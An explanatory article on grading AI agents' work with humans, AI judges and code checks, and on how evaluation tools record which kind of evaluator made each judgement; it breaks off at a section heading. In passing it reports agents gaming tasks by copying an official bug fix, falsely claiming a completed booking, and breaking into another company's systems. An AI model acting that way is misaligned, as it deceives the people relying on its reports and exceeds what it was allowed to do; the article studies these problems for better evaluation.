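# Human and AI evaluators of AI agents' work, and how records show who made each judgement

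## How the work of AI agents is graded, and by whom

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a database. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix software, prepare insurance approvals and write reports. Before they rely on an agent, and while they run it, they want to know how often its work is good enough, so an evaluator has to judge each piece of work. The evaluator may be a person, a second AI model or an ordinary computer program. Many organisations keep human and AI grades together in a mixed record and report a single figure from it. The meaning of a claim such as "the agent passed 77% of its tasks" depends on who or what graded them.

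### What there is to grade

A test of a simple chatbot has a question, an answer and a mark. An agent produces more to examine: the final output (a report, a message, a piece of code), the transcript (the full log of what the agent wrote, did and received during the task), and any changes the agent made outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which can end its transcript by saying the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026), an early proposal for a common evaluation format, proposes that the log include the agent's plans, every tool call with its parameters and response, the reasoning between calls, and side effects such as database writes and modified files.

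This makes grading harder, and not only because there is more to read. An early error can spoil everything after it. Some failures do not show in any single message and have nothing to do with how well the last answer reads. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, give the example of an agent that asks a customer for information they have already supplied, or contradicts an earlier commitment. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) adds missed tool calls, gradual drift away from a policy and weak recovery from mistakes.

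An agent can also reach the right result by a method that nobody would accept. Wattamwar and colleagues describe an agent that has to fix a software bug and instead searches the web, finds the project's public history and copies the official fix. The software works, but the test hasn't measured the agent's ability to fix bugs. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton-led group writing about their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, conclude that an evaluator has to examine how the agent did the work as well as the result. A good solution can also fail a test. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem in a public test, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but failed the test as written.

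### Three kinds of evaluator

An invented task shows how the evaluators differ. A company asks an agent to write a quarterly report for a foreign subsidiary. The agent queries the accounts database, converts the balances from euros to dollars, fills in a spreadsheet and adds a few pages of commentary. Company policy is to convert at the rate on 30 June, the last day of the quarter, but the agent ran on 8 July and used that day's rate.

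A code check adds up the lines and confirms that they match the totals. An AI judge compares the report with a rubric, the written criteria that an evaluator has to apply. The criteria are that the report covers every line of business, states the exchange rate and explains large changes since the last quarter. The judge passes the report, but an accountant who then checks the date of the exchange rate fails it.

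The check on the quarterly report worked as designed. A code check is a fixed program, such as a unit test or a comparison of database states, and this one tested only whether the lines added up to the total. They did, because the wrong rate changed every converted line and their total by the same proportion. Anthropic's guide lists speed, low cost and reproducibility as strengths of code checks, and gives their main weakness as brittleness when valid work takes a form the programmer did not expect. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that the guide mentions, an agent can fail through no fault of its own if a task asks for a script without saying where to save it and the test checks only one location. The check on the quarterly report could easily have caught the error if someone had thought to add a line comparing the rate with the official one for 30 June.

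An AI judge is an AI model that a prompt instructs to grade work. The literature also uses "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model) and "autograder". *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the standard arrangement as a function,

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the work, $C$ is the context that somebody supplies along with it, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Much depends on $C$. If it holds the report and the rubric but not the company's conversion policy, the judge can confirm that the report states a rate and has no means of telling whether the rate is the right one. Luo and Gao, who work at Meta, make the same point about a shop's agent that tells a customer "we ship to that address in three days": whether this is correct depends on a fact about that one shop, which the evaluator may not have. Some newer judges can look for further evidence themselves, which eases the problem where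 the evidence is within their reach. A judge may also return different verdicts on the same work from one run to the next, and it has biases of its own.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) credits Zheng and colleagues with popularising AI judging in 2023 through MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two tests of conversational systems. Evaluators had long had to choose between people, who judged meaning well but could not keep up with the volume, and automatic metrics, which were fast enough but missed the meaning. AI judging offered a way out of that choice.

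The accountant knew something that was in neither the program nor the rubric. People usually pay human experts for this kind of knowledge. Anthropic calls human grading the "gold standard" for quality, but notes that it is slow, expensive and often hard to get from real experts at scale. Human reviewers also miss things. In one of Luo and Gao's audits, the AI judge was better than human reviewers with AI assistance at detecting when a business had never supplied the information its agent needed. Luo and Gao suggest that automation may suit systematic checks of machine-readable records, but they have no uncertainty intervals for the difference and do not claim that the difference holds in general.

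Teams also use human judgements as reference labels for measuring other evaluators, and they need these labels to tell how good an AI judge is. Wattamwar and colleagues say a team should have at least 100 human-labelled examples before it trusts a judge. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives 100 as a practical lower bound for the test set of an early-stage system.

| Evaluator | What it works from | Rough cost per 1,000 judgements | What it can miss |
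|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | Files, database states or log entries that the program names in advance | $0.01 for an exact match | Any error nobody wrote a test for; valid work in an unexpected form |
| AI judge | The work, the rubric and whatever context somebody supplies | $10–50 | Facts outside that context |
| Human | The work, often part of the transcript, and the person's own knowledge | $1,000 or more | Details in long logs and large tables; points outside the person's expertise |

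Commey approximated the costs in the table from earlier studies rather than measuring them. The human figure of $1,000 per thousand judgements looks low for grading agents' work. A dollar per judgement may pay for a quick look at a short answer, but it will not pay for an accountant to read a quarterly report.

A code check and an AI judge can together still miss problems in an agent's work. Wattamwar and colleagues describe a design that combines the two for an analysis of property prices. A program verifies the numbers, an AI judge verifies that the statistical method is valid, and the work fails if either of them rejects it. The design is sensible, but in the form described above it would have passed the quarterly report.

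### Why teams use both people and AI judges

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents already in use or in pilot. Of the 31 who answered the question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to validate the agent's output, 52% used an AI judge and 42% used fixed rules. 39% combined an AI judge with human verification. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, and every team that used an AI judge paired it with human review. In the arrangement the paper describes, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the confident ones.

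Thirty-one answers is a small sample, and people from the researchers' own professional networks are probably overrepresented. The 74% may also overstate human grading somewhat, because in production "human-in-the-loop" often means an engineer approving an action before it takes effect, which is closer to supervision than to grading. Still, *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, also found that participants relied heavily on human judgement for the time being, although they wanted automated evaluation that scales.

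Expert grading takes so long that teams are under pressure to automate it. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of AI models on professional tasks, experts compared unlabelled pieces of work. The tasks would take a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took over an hour. For each model, the researchers drew three samples on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each sample, which makes 1,980 comparisons. Grading one model once therefore takes about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of one expert's working time. A team that changes its agent every week cannot grade each version this way. OpenAI built an automated grader that is faster and cheaper. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI still recommends expert grading and does not regard the automated grader as a full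 substitute.

When a log is too long for a person to read in the time available, the practical choice is to have an AI read it or leave it unread. Chen and colleagues report that evaluators struggle to inspect the many logs that agents produce, and they cite the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators used other agents to search the logs for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this approach had its own limitations and biases.

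The need for expertise, however, favours human evaluators. Pan and colleagues argue that human evaluation dominates because customer support, personnel work and compliance require judgement that a fixed rule does not capture, and because few kinds of work come with ready-made tests, as code does. A mistake by an AI agent working in insurance may surface only weeks later, as a refused claim or a delayed approval.

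There is also some evidence that people and an AI judge grade more accurately together than either does alone. Luo and Gao compared three ways of deciding whether a business agent had completed its customer's task. For one agent, the AI judge alone was right in 75.6% of cases, people alone in 67.9%, and people working with the judge in 82.1%. For a second agent, the figures were 75.0%, 75.0% and 81.7%. These results are consistent with people and AI judges making different mistakes and catching some of each other's. But the study is observational and gives no confidence intervals, and part of the gain could be noise.

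Software now makes it easy to mix code-based metrics with AI judgements. Google's product announcement *Agent and Model Evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* describes a platform where a customer can define one metric in Python code and another as a prompt to an AI judge, and the same registry holds both. This is convenient, and it puts scores produced in quite different ways side by side.

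### The running example: 100 pieces of work

Suppose the agent has produced 100 pieces of work like the quarterly report. A human evaluator and the AI judge each grade all 100 without access to the other's verdicts. The numbers are invented and stay the same from here on.

| | AI judge passes | AI judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Human fails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
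| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The report with the wrong exchange rate is one of the 20 in the lower left cell, which the judge passed and the human failed. The judge failed only three that the human passed, so most of its errors were passing reports it should have failed.

Take the human grade as correct for the moment. Then 60 pieces of work are good and 40 are bad. The judge passes 57 of the 60 good ones, which is 95%, and 20 of the 40 bad ones, which is 50%. The second of these numbers is the judge's false-pass rate, the share of bad work that an evaluator passes. An organisation that published only the judge's grades would report a success rate of 77%, against 60% by the human's. (The two evaluators also happen to agree on 77 of the 100 pieces, the 57 that both pass plus the 20 that both fail. This is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, and the two 77s measure different things.)

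The judge passed 77 pieces of work, of which 57 were good and 20 were bad. No one can tell the two groups apart from the judge's grades alone. *Grading the Grader* (2026), which examined the grading of an AI data-analysis system on 153 numerical tasks, makes the general point that a grade depends on both how well the agent did and how well the grader could detect it, and that only human labels make it possible to separate the two. A team without those labels may spend weeks improving the agent when the problem is in the grader.

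The calculation assumes that the human is right, which is not always true. *Human gold standards are built, not given*, a column in the Hindustan Times, gives the hypothetical example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed the advice would miss the deadline. Two accountants could likewise disagree about the quarterly report if the company's exchange-rate policy were less clear than it is in our example. The quarterly report example still treats the human grade as correct because the calculation needs a fixed reference, and a later section examines how far that assumption holds.

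## How a record shows who made each judgement

In the running example, the accountant and the AI judge both graded all 100 pieces of work, and the accountant passed 60% while the AI judge passed 77%. Few companies would pay for both grades on everything. Suppose the company instead assigns each piece at random to one of them. If each grades half, the pass rate in the record will be about 68.5%. In the next quarter the accountant has less time and grades only a tenth of the work, and the rate rises to about 75.3%. A manager who sees only the total will think the agent has improved by almost seven points, although the agent has not changed.

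With $h$ for the share of the work that the human grades, the expected figure is

$$\text{recorded pass rate} = 0.60\,h + 0.77\,(1-h) = 0.77 - 0.17\,h.$$

Every ten-point cut in the human's share of the grading adds 1.7 points to the recorded pass rate. The same effect can hide a real decline in the agent's work. Suppose only 50 of every 100 reports are now good, while the judge still passes 95% of good reports and 50% of bad ones. The human's pass rate drops to 50% and the judge's to 72.5%. If the human grades a tenth of the reports, the recorded rate is about 70%, higher than the 68.5% from the quarter when the agent was better.

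The company can fix this by storing the evaluator type (human, AI judge or code) with each judgement. It can then report the human and AI pass rates separately, and anyone can check whether the mix of evaluators has changed. The two rates are comparable here because the company divided the work at random. If the accountant had taken the most difficult reports, the gap between the rates would partly reflect that difficulty.

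### Other reasons to tag the evaluator

The simplest use of the tags is filtering. A developer may want only the failures that people found, or only the failed code checks, and can't select either from a record without tags.

Measuring the judge's accuracy also depends on the tags. If the record in the running example held two unlabelled grades for each piece of work, a reader could count the 23 disagreements but couldn't tell whether the judge was too lenient or too strict, or calculate its false-pass rate.

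Knowing who or what gave a grade also helps people investigate it. An accountant can explain why she failed a report. To understand a mistake by an AI judge, somebody has to look at its prompt and the material it received, and for a mistake by a code check, somebody has to look at the program. MLflow's *Feedback Collection*, a guide to an open-source platform for developing and monitoring AI applications, recommends clear attribution partly so that people outside the team can see how the team measures quality and who does the measuring.

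The same guide suggests using feedback, especially human corrections, as training data. If a tag showing who gave a grade is missing, the company could accidentally include the old judge's grades when it tries to train a better judge on human ones. Half of the bad reports the old judge graded would be marked as passes, and the new judge would learn to repeat the error the company was trying to remove.

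### Fields for the kind of evaluator

MLflow records the source of a judgement most explicitly. Every judgement has a source, made up of a type and an identifier. The type can be `HUMAN`, `LLM_JUDGE`, `CODE` or `SOURCE_TYPE_UNSPECIFIED`. MLflow rejects anything else except an older label, `AI_JUDGE`, which for now it converts to `LLM_JUDGE` with a warning. The identifier is free text. MLflow's examples are an email address for a person, a model name such as "gpt-4o-mini" for an AI judge, and the path to a script for a code check. If someone supplies a type but no identifier, MLflow records the identifier as "default".

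The type alone separates the 60% from the 77%. The identifier matters when there are several evaluators of the same type. If three accountants grade reports and one of them passes nearly everything, a record that lists all three as `HUMAN` and "default" will show only that human grades vary. MLflow rates "response_validator_v2.1_prod" as an excellent identifier for a program because it includes the version and the environment, and "validator" as a poor one. By that standard, some of its own examples for AI judges give too little detail. "gpt-4-evaluator" identifies a model family and a role, but a judge's behaviour also depends on its prompt, rubric and settings, which the next section covers.

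MLflow leaves this further detail to metadata, a set of extra fields that each team defines for itself. The guide's example for a human review gives the reviewer's expertise, the time the review took (45 seconds), the reviewer's confidence and the version of the criteria. These facts would be useful for any human grade. For example, a 45-second review of a quarterly report deserves less weight than a two-hour one, but both would be labelled `HUMAN`. However, the fields are optional, and teams may use different names for the same one, such as "reviewer_expertise" and "role", so they are hard to compare across organisations.

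Phoenix, an open-source evaluation tool from Arize, has a similar field called `kind`. According to Arize Phoenix's *Evals*, its values are "human", "llm" and "code". Phoenix attaches this label to the evaluator, which a programmer defines once and then runs on many pieces of work, whereas MLflow attaches a source to each judgement. Labelling the evaluator avoids repetition and prevents the same judge from appearing under two types by accident, but one wrong label affects every grade the evaluator produces.

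Phoenix can generate a short description of an evaluator. According to the documentation, this description includes the evaluator's name, its kind, the inputs it needs and whether a high score is good or bad. The documentation does not list an AI judge's model or prompt among the contents, so if a company changed the model but kept the name, the old and new judges would have matching descriptions.

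### When nobody fills in the field

The comments in MLflow's source code describe information about the source as mandatory. The functions that people use to log judgements nevertheless accept a judgement without it and fill in a default. MLflow's documentation gives a different default for each of three functions:

- A grade or comment on the agent's work ("feedback") becomes `CODE`.
- A statement of what the right answer would have been (an "expectation") becomes `HUMAN`.
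- A link between a piece of work and a known problem (an "issue") becomes `LLM_JUDGE`.

The defaults are guesses about typical use. They are understandable, since scripts log many grades, people usually supply the correct answers, and automatic scans find many of the issues. But once a default is in the record, it looks the same as a label that somebody chose.

An example in MLflow's documentation shows how a default can record the wrong source for a grade. The example is meant to show how to log a grade from an AI judge. It includes a faithfulness score of 0.9, a one-sentence rationale and, in the metadata, the model name gpt-4o-mini, but it omits the source. The standard function for logging grades builds the same object and sends it the same way, and its documented default source is `CODE`. Going by the documentation, a developer who copied the example would therefore record every AI grade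 as the work of a fixed program.

If this happened in the running example, the accountant's half of the work would have a pass rate of 60% under `HUMAN`, and the judge's half would have 77% under `CODE`. A search for `LLM_JUDGE` would find nothing. A reader would reasonably but wrongly infer that a program had verified half of the reports and would return the same result if run again. The actual code check, which only adds up the lines, would be in the same group as the judge. Most people would also trust the 77% more than they should, because a program seems less likely than a language model to pass bad work because it is persuasively written.

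MLflow has a value for cases like this, `SOURCE_TYPE_UNSPECIFIED`. In a record that mixes human and AI judgements, using it would be safer than guessing, because it would show that the source is missing and somebody could add it later.

Documented defaults can also differ between versions. When MLflow's function for logging expectations was still experimental, the documentation listed its default as `CODE`; it now lists `HUMAN`. Either the software changed or somebody corrected the documentation. Either way, an analyst who finds an old reference label marked `CODE` cannot be sure that a program wrote it. This matters because teams measure their judges against these labels.

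Arize Phoenix has the same weakness. Programmers specify an evaluator's kind when they use its basic evaluator class, but Phoenix also offers a shortcut that turns any ordinary function into an evaluator and labels it "code" unless the programmer chooses another kind. A function that sends the report to a language model and returns the model's answer is therefore labelled "code" by default, although it is an AI judge.

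Arize's separate client library labels each evaluator `CODE` or `LLM`, with `CODE` as the fallback. It provides one template for code evaluators and another for AI judges, and according to its comments, the two differ only in the label. The label depends on which template the programmer picks, and the software does not check it against what the evaluator does. For example, an evaluator built from the code template is labelled `CODE` even if it calls a language model.

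Judgements that people enter through a web interface are less likely to lack a source. When a reviewer adds feedback in MLflow's web interface, for example, MLflow attaches the reviewer's user information as the source. Missing sources are mostly a risk for judgements submitted by scripts, which include nearly all AI grades and human grades that a company collects in its own software and imports later.

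### Labels for the route a judgement took

Two other widely used products, LangSmith and Langfuse, have a source field whose values mainly describe how a judgement entered the system. The field has almost the same name as MLflow's, so the difference is easy to overlook.

LangSmith is LangChain's product for monitoring and testing agents. LangChain gives "api", "app" and "evaluator" as examples of a judgement's source type. The value "api" means that a program delivered the judgement through an API, an interface for sending data between programs. LangChain's technical specification distinguishes four sources: two routes by which a judgement arrives (the app and the API) and two kinds of evaluator (a model and an automatic evaluator).

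If a developer logs a grade through LangSmith's programming library without choosing a type, LangSmith records the type as API. The accountant might grade reports in the company's own accounting software, which forwards her verdicts to LangSmith. The AI judge and the check on the totals might run in a nightly script. Unless the developer sets the type, all three sets of grades have the same recorded source, and the pass rate again mixes them without showing which grades came from which evaluator.

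A grade that a person enters in LangSmith itself is easier to trace. In a sample record from LangChain, a correctness score of 1.0 comes with the type "app" and a user identifier. The identifier points to an account, which is usually good evidence that a person was involved.

LangSmith also lets developers store the identifier of the run that produced a piece of model-generated feedback. If the company logs its AI judge's runs as well as its agent's, an investigator can trace the verdict on the quarterly report to the run in which the judge reached it, and look there for the prompt and material the judge received. This is much better evidence than a model name in a text field, but storing the identifier is optional, and it only helps while the company keeps the judge's logs.

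Langfuse, an open-source platform for the same purpose, automatically sets the field to `API`, `EVAL` or `ANNOTATION`. It reserves `EVAL` for its internal evaluators and does not accept it on scores from outside. This protects the label from misuse, but it also prevents an AI judge that the company runs on its own servers from using it. The judge's scores are normally labelled `API`, as are any human grades and code checks that the company sends the same way.

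The label `ANNOTATION` will often mark a human grade, but Langfuse also tells developers to use it for scores they fill in advance, for instance with a language model, for a human reviewer to verify. Until the reviewer checks it, a score from a language model is an AI grade under a label that most readers would take to mean a person. What to call it afterwards is a harder question, which the next section covers. An analyst who wants to count human grades should look at the source and at Langfuse's optional fields for the author's user identifier and the review queue.

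An engineer tracing a broken import needs to know which part of a system sent a score, and these labels record that. But someone who exports the scores and reads "api" as "automatic" and "annotation" as "human" may be wrong about who made each judgement.

### Formats without an evaluator type

Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing AI models, records who edited a log after a test has run. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes a provenance entry that gives the time of the edit, its author and, optionally, a reason and metadata. The same entry accompanies new labels on a log, decisions to declare some results invalid, and changes to settings while a test is running.

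The author field is free text, and no separate field records whether the author is human or AI. If the accountant edits the log, the author might be "L. Brandt". If an AI agent edits it, the author might be "regrading-agent" or the name of the engineer who started the agent. A reader who knows the team can probably tell these apart, but a program sorting ten thousand edits cannot reliably do so.

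A team can record the evaluator type in a score's metadata, but a later edit can remove it. When somebody edits a score in Inspect and supplies new metadata, the new set replaces the old one, so UK AISI warns users to carry over any entries they want to keep. If the judge's score has the entry "evaluator: AI" and the accountant corrects the score and adds a note in new metadata, the current score will have no evaluator type unless she copies the old entry or writes a new one. The earlier metadata stays in the score's history, but a report that uses only current scores will omit it.

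OpenTelemetry has the widest potential reach of the formats here because it is a shared standard, not a product, and companies use it to move logs and measurements between tools. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a standard message for the result of an evaluation, but no field in that message identifies the evaluator or its type. The message must include the name of the metric and, where they apply, a score and a label such as "pass". An explanation and an identifier for the judged response are recommended, and another field records the type of error if the evaluation failed.

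The omission is awkward because the convention itself acknowledges that a score's meaning depends on the scale and the evaluator. A 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, so OpenTelemetry asks developers to document the labels they use. It also recommends attaching the result to the operation being evaluated. This links the verdict on the quarterly report to the agent's work, but not to whoever reached the verdict.

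This version of the convention has the status "Development", and the project has since moved its AI conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release there by 21 August. Wang's summary of the evaluation message after the move mentions a score, a label, an explanation and a link to the response, but again no evaluator. The summary may leave fields out, and it appeared on the blog of TrueFoundry, which sells related software. The convention is still changing, so an evaluator field could still be added. Until then, companies can add their own fields, but other companies' software will not be able to interpret them.

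A transfer between tools can therefore lose the tag. The standard OpenTelemetry fields have no place for MLflow's `HUMAN` and `LLM_JUDGE` tags. If the company keeps its grades in MLflow and exports them using only those fields, the receiving system gets 100 verdicts and a pass rate of 68.5%, with no record of which verdicts came from a person and which from an LLM judge.

### What each format stores

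The table compares the fields that bear on the evaluator's identity. For Inspect it covers edits to a log.

| Format | Requires or fills in | Allows | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | A source type (human, AI judge, code or unspecified), with a default if the source is missing | An identifier, a rationale, metadata | A sign that the type is a default and nobody chose it |
| Phoenix | A name and a kind (human, AI or code); the shortcut assumes code | A human, AI or code label on any evaluator | The model and prompt in the documented description of an evaluator |
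| LangSmith | A source type, which is API by default in the programming library | A user identifier, details of the source, a link to the judge's own run | A way to tell human from AI among grades marked only "api" |
| Langfuse | A source: API, internal evaluator or annotation | An author, a review queue, metadata | A separate value for an AI judge that runs outside Langfuse |
| Inspect | A time and a free-text author | A reason, metadata | A field for human or AI |
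| OpenTelemetry | The name of the metric, and a score or label where they apply | An explanation, a link to the response | Any field for the evaluator |

A company that uses one of the last four can still keep a good record if it chooses its own field for the evaluator type, fills it in every time and tells whoever receives the data what the field means. MLflow users have less to define themselves, but they should set the source explicitly and treat "default" as a warning.

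### The quarterly report as a record

*Label during development*, a guide from Databricks, a data company whose platform includes MLflow, sets out the full structure of a judgement. The record below uses that structure for the quarterly report but omits a few technical fields. The names, times and metadata are invented. "Trace" is MLflow's word for a transcript.

```json
[
  {
    "trace_id": "tr-quarterly-report",
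    "assessment_name": "totals_match",
    "source": {
      "source_type": "CODE",
      "source_id": "check_totals_v1.3"
    },
    "feedback": { "value": true },
    "rationale": "The lines add up to the stated totals.",
    "create_time": "2026-07-08T16:02:11Z",
    "valid": true
  },
  {
    "trace_id": "tr-quarterly-report",
    "assessment_name": "report_acceptable",
    "source": {
      "source_type": "LLM_JUDGE",
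      "source_id": "report_judge_v4"
    },
    "feedback": { "value": true },
    "rationale": "All lines of business covered; rate stated; large changes explained.",
    "metadata": {
      "criteria": "rubric 2.0",
      "saw_other_grades": "no"
    },
    "create_time": "2026-07-08T16:03:40Z",
    "valid": true
  },
  {
    "trace_id": "tr-quarterly-report",
    "assessment_name": "report_acceptable",
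    "source": {
      "source_type": "HUMAN",
      "source_id": "l.brandt@example.com"
    },
    "feedback": { "value": false },
    "rationale": "Uses the rate of 8 July. Policy requires 30 June.",
    "metadata": {
      "criteria": "rubric 2.0 and conversion policy",
      "saw_other_grades": "no"
    },
    "create_time": "2026-07-10T09:25:03Z",
    "valid": true
  }
]
```

The judge and the accountant have the same assessment name because both decided whether the report was acceptable, so a team can compare their verdicts. The code check has a different name because it answered a narrower question. A dashboard that ignored the names would count two passes out of three and give the report a meaningless score of 67%.

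The recorded criteria show why the accountant and the judge disagreed, since only the accountant's include the conversion policy. Without them, a reader might conclude that the judge had misread the report. The entry about other grades shows that neither evaluator had seen the other's verdict, which matters if the company wants to measure the judge by comparing the two verdicts.

Two other fields in the structure affect how a team should count judgements. One can link a judgement to a single step of the agent's work instead of the whole. If the accountant had attached her verdict to the currency conversion alone, it would belong in a count of conversion errors, not in the pass rate for reports. The other can hold an error in place of a value. Databricks gives the example of an AI judge that exceeds its usage limit. The report then has no grade from that judge, and counting the missing value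 as a fail would blame the agent for a fault in the grading system.

The pass rate alone also doesn't show whether both evaluators graded every report or each graded half. If both grade all 100 reports, the record holds 200 verdicts on acceptability, of which 60 + 77 = 137 are passes. That is 68.5%, the same as when each evaluator grades half.

Whoever writes an entry supplies all of these labels, and the software accepts `HUMAN` from either a script or a person. A later section describes how an auditor can check whether a label is accurate.

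### The evaluator and the evaluating organisation

When the company publishes its result, readers will probably ask who did the evaluation. The answer could be the evaluating organisation, which ran the evaluation and reports its result, or the evaluator that made each judgement.

Formats for sharing published results have focused on which organisation ran the evaluation. Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards both record the evaluating organisation's relationship to the model's developer. An evaluation is first-party if the developer ran it and third-party if somebody else did. This matters because a developer has an interest in a good score and can choose which results to publish. But it does not show whether people, AI judges or programs did the grading.

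The running example shows why the two questions need separate answers. Suppose the agent's developer hires an accountant to grade all 100 reports and publishes her result, a first-party evaluation with a pass rate of 60%. An independent laboratory then grades the same reports with the AI judge and publishes a third-party result of 77%. A reader who knew only which result was first-party and which was third-party would probably trust the laboratory's more, even though 20 of the reports it passed are bad.

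An evaluation can change from first-party to third-party without any change in who grades the work or how. OpenAI's GDPval, which uses human experts as graders, is a first-party evaluation when the model is OpenAI's. If the same experts followed the same procedure with another company's model, the evaluation would be third-party.

The organisation can influence the grading because it chooses the evaluators, writes the rubric and decides what material they see. An independent laboratory may also use an AI judge from the company whose agent it is testing. That judge is arguably not independent, but a field for the organisation's relationship to the developer would still read "third-party".

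If people and AI both grade the work, the company also needs to publish their pass rates separately, with the number of reports behind each rate and how it decided which reports went to the accountant. Suppose it says only that the overall pass rate was 68.5% and that people graded half of the work. Readers couldn't tell whether the human pass rate was 60% and the AI pass rate 77%, the reverse, or 68.5% for both.

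## When a judgement is neither purely human nor purely AI

The accountant and the AI judge each graded the quarterly report without seeing the other's verdict. Suppose the company now shows the accountant the judge's verdict with every report, already filled in as her grade, and she either approves or changes that verdict. MLflow would still label her grades `HUMAN`, because a person entered them. But the company would no longer know what she would have decided alone, so it could not use her grades to measure the judge's accuracy.

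Other mixtures are just as hard to see in the record. The accountant may read the LLM judge's grade before entering her own, or grade from an AI's summary of the transcript. She may also write the rubric the judge applies, so a grade recorded under `LLM_JUDGE` follows her standard. A hired annotator may paste the whole task into a chatbot without telling anyone.

### Grading with the AI's answer in view

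The Hindustan Times column on human gold standards describes a controlled study from the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society for language technology. The column does not name the study, but the description fits an experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They hired 410 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to label excerpts from community conversations with their themes. The main task used 20 possible labels and 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

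A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, one as plain text, one as text with a note that the suggestions came from AI, and one as answers already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save time in the New York task. Annotators spent 54 seconds on an excerpt without the suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference. Assisted annotators felt more confident in their answers, but did no better or worse on simple questions that tested whether they understood the task.

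The suggestions greatly changed which labels annotators chose. Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. With suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, even in the group that knew the suggestions came from AI. For example, the label for people who based their vaccination decision on data appeared 4 times in the control group's results and 19 times in the results of the group given plain-text suggestions.

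Schroeder and colleagues then treated the majority labels as correct and scored GPT-4 against them using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding correct labels and penalises adding wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's labels were identical in both comparisons, and the scores rose because the people whose labels were treated as correct had copied some of them from the model.

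The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the accountant sees the judge's verdicts before she grades. She still corrects the three good reports that the judge failed, but she accepts 15 of the 20 bad ones that it passed. Her recorded pass rate rises from 60% to 75%, and her agreement with the judge from 77% to 92%. By her new grades only 25 reports are bad, and the judge passed five of those, so its measured false-pass rate falls from 50% to 20%. The judge is exactly as lenient as before. If she accepts $k$ of the 20, then

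$$\text{measured false-pass rate} = \frac{20-k}{40-k},$$

which reaches zero when she accepts them all.

Fifteen out of 20 may be too pessimistic for an accountant, because the labels in the New York task were a matter of interpretation and the crowdworkers had no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that had looked for automation bias, the habit of relying too readily on a machine's suggestion. Nine found it and four did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine that found it also used experts on realistic tasks, but their evidence for it was much weaker. The studies differ in many other ways, so expertise may not be the whole explanation.

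The problem also arises in factual tasks, where there is a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports, which is close to what our accountant does. Requiring participants to correct each error they flagged made them less engaged, and they accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. The strongest predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, with sceptics catching errors more reliably than enthusiasts.

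The finding about corrections matters for the design of a grading screen. If the accountant can approve a pass with one click but has to write a paragraph to fail a report, the screen encourages her to pass it. Presentation also seems to have mattered in the New York task. When GPT-4's labels were already highlighted, all five annotators chose 38% of them, compared with 8% in the control group. For the other two formats, the figure could be as low as 28%. A record should therefore distinguish a grade that a person approved from one she entered herself after seeing the AI's verdict.

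In Luo and Gao's comparison, people working with the judge were right more often than people alone or the judge alone, so a company may reasonably prefer AI-assisted grades when deciding which reports to send out. But these grades are poor reference labels for evaluating the judge that assisted, because they may repeat its mistakes. High agreement between several assisted reviewers is also weak evidence that their grades are correct if they all saw the same suggestion.

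### Grading from an AI's summary

If a transcript is too long for the accountant to read, the company may have an AI summarise it for her. For the quarterly report, the summary might accurately state that the agent queried the accounts, converted the balances to dollars and completed the spreadsheet, but leave out the date of the exchange rate, which appears only in the transcript. The accountant would have failed the report if she had seen the date, but without it she has no reason to.

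A reviewer's scepticism helps less with an AI-written summary than with a suggested verdict. A careful reviewer with the full transcript can overrule a bad suggestion, but a reviewer who sees only the summary can't weigh facts it leaves out. Choosing which facts are relevant is in effect part of the judgement, and the model has already done that part. The resulting grade is still labelled `HUMAN`, and a later analyst who compares it with the AI judge's verdict will find that the two agree. That agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is correct, and weaker still if the same model wrote the summary and acted as the judge.

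### A person's rubric in an AI's hands

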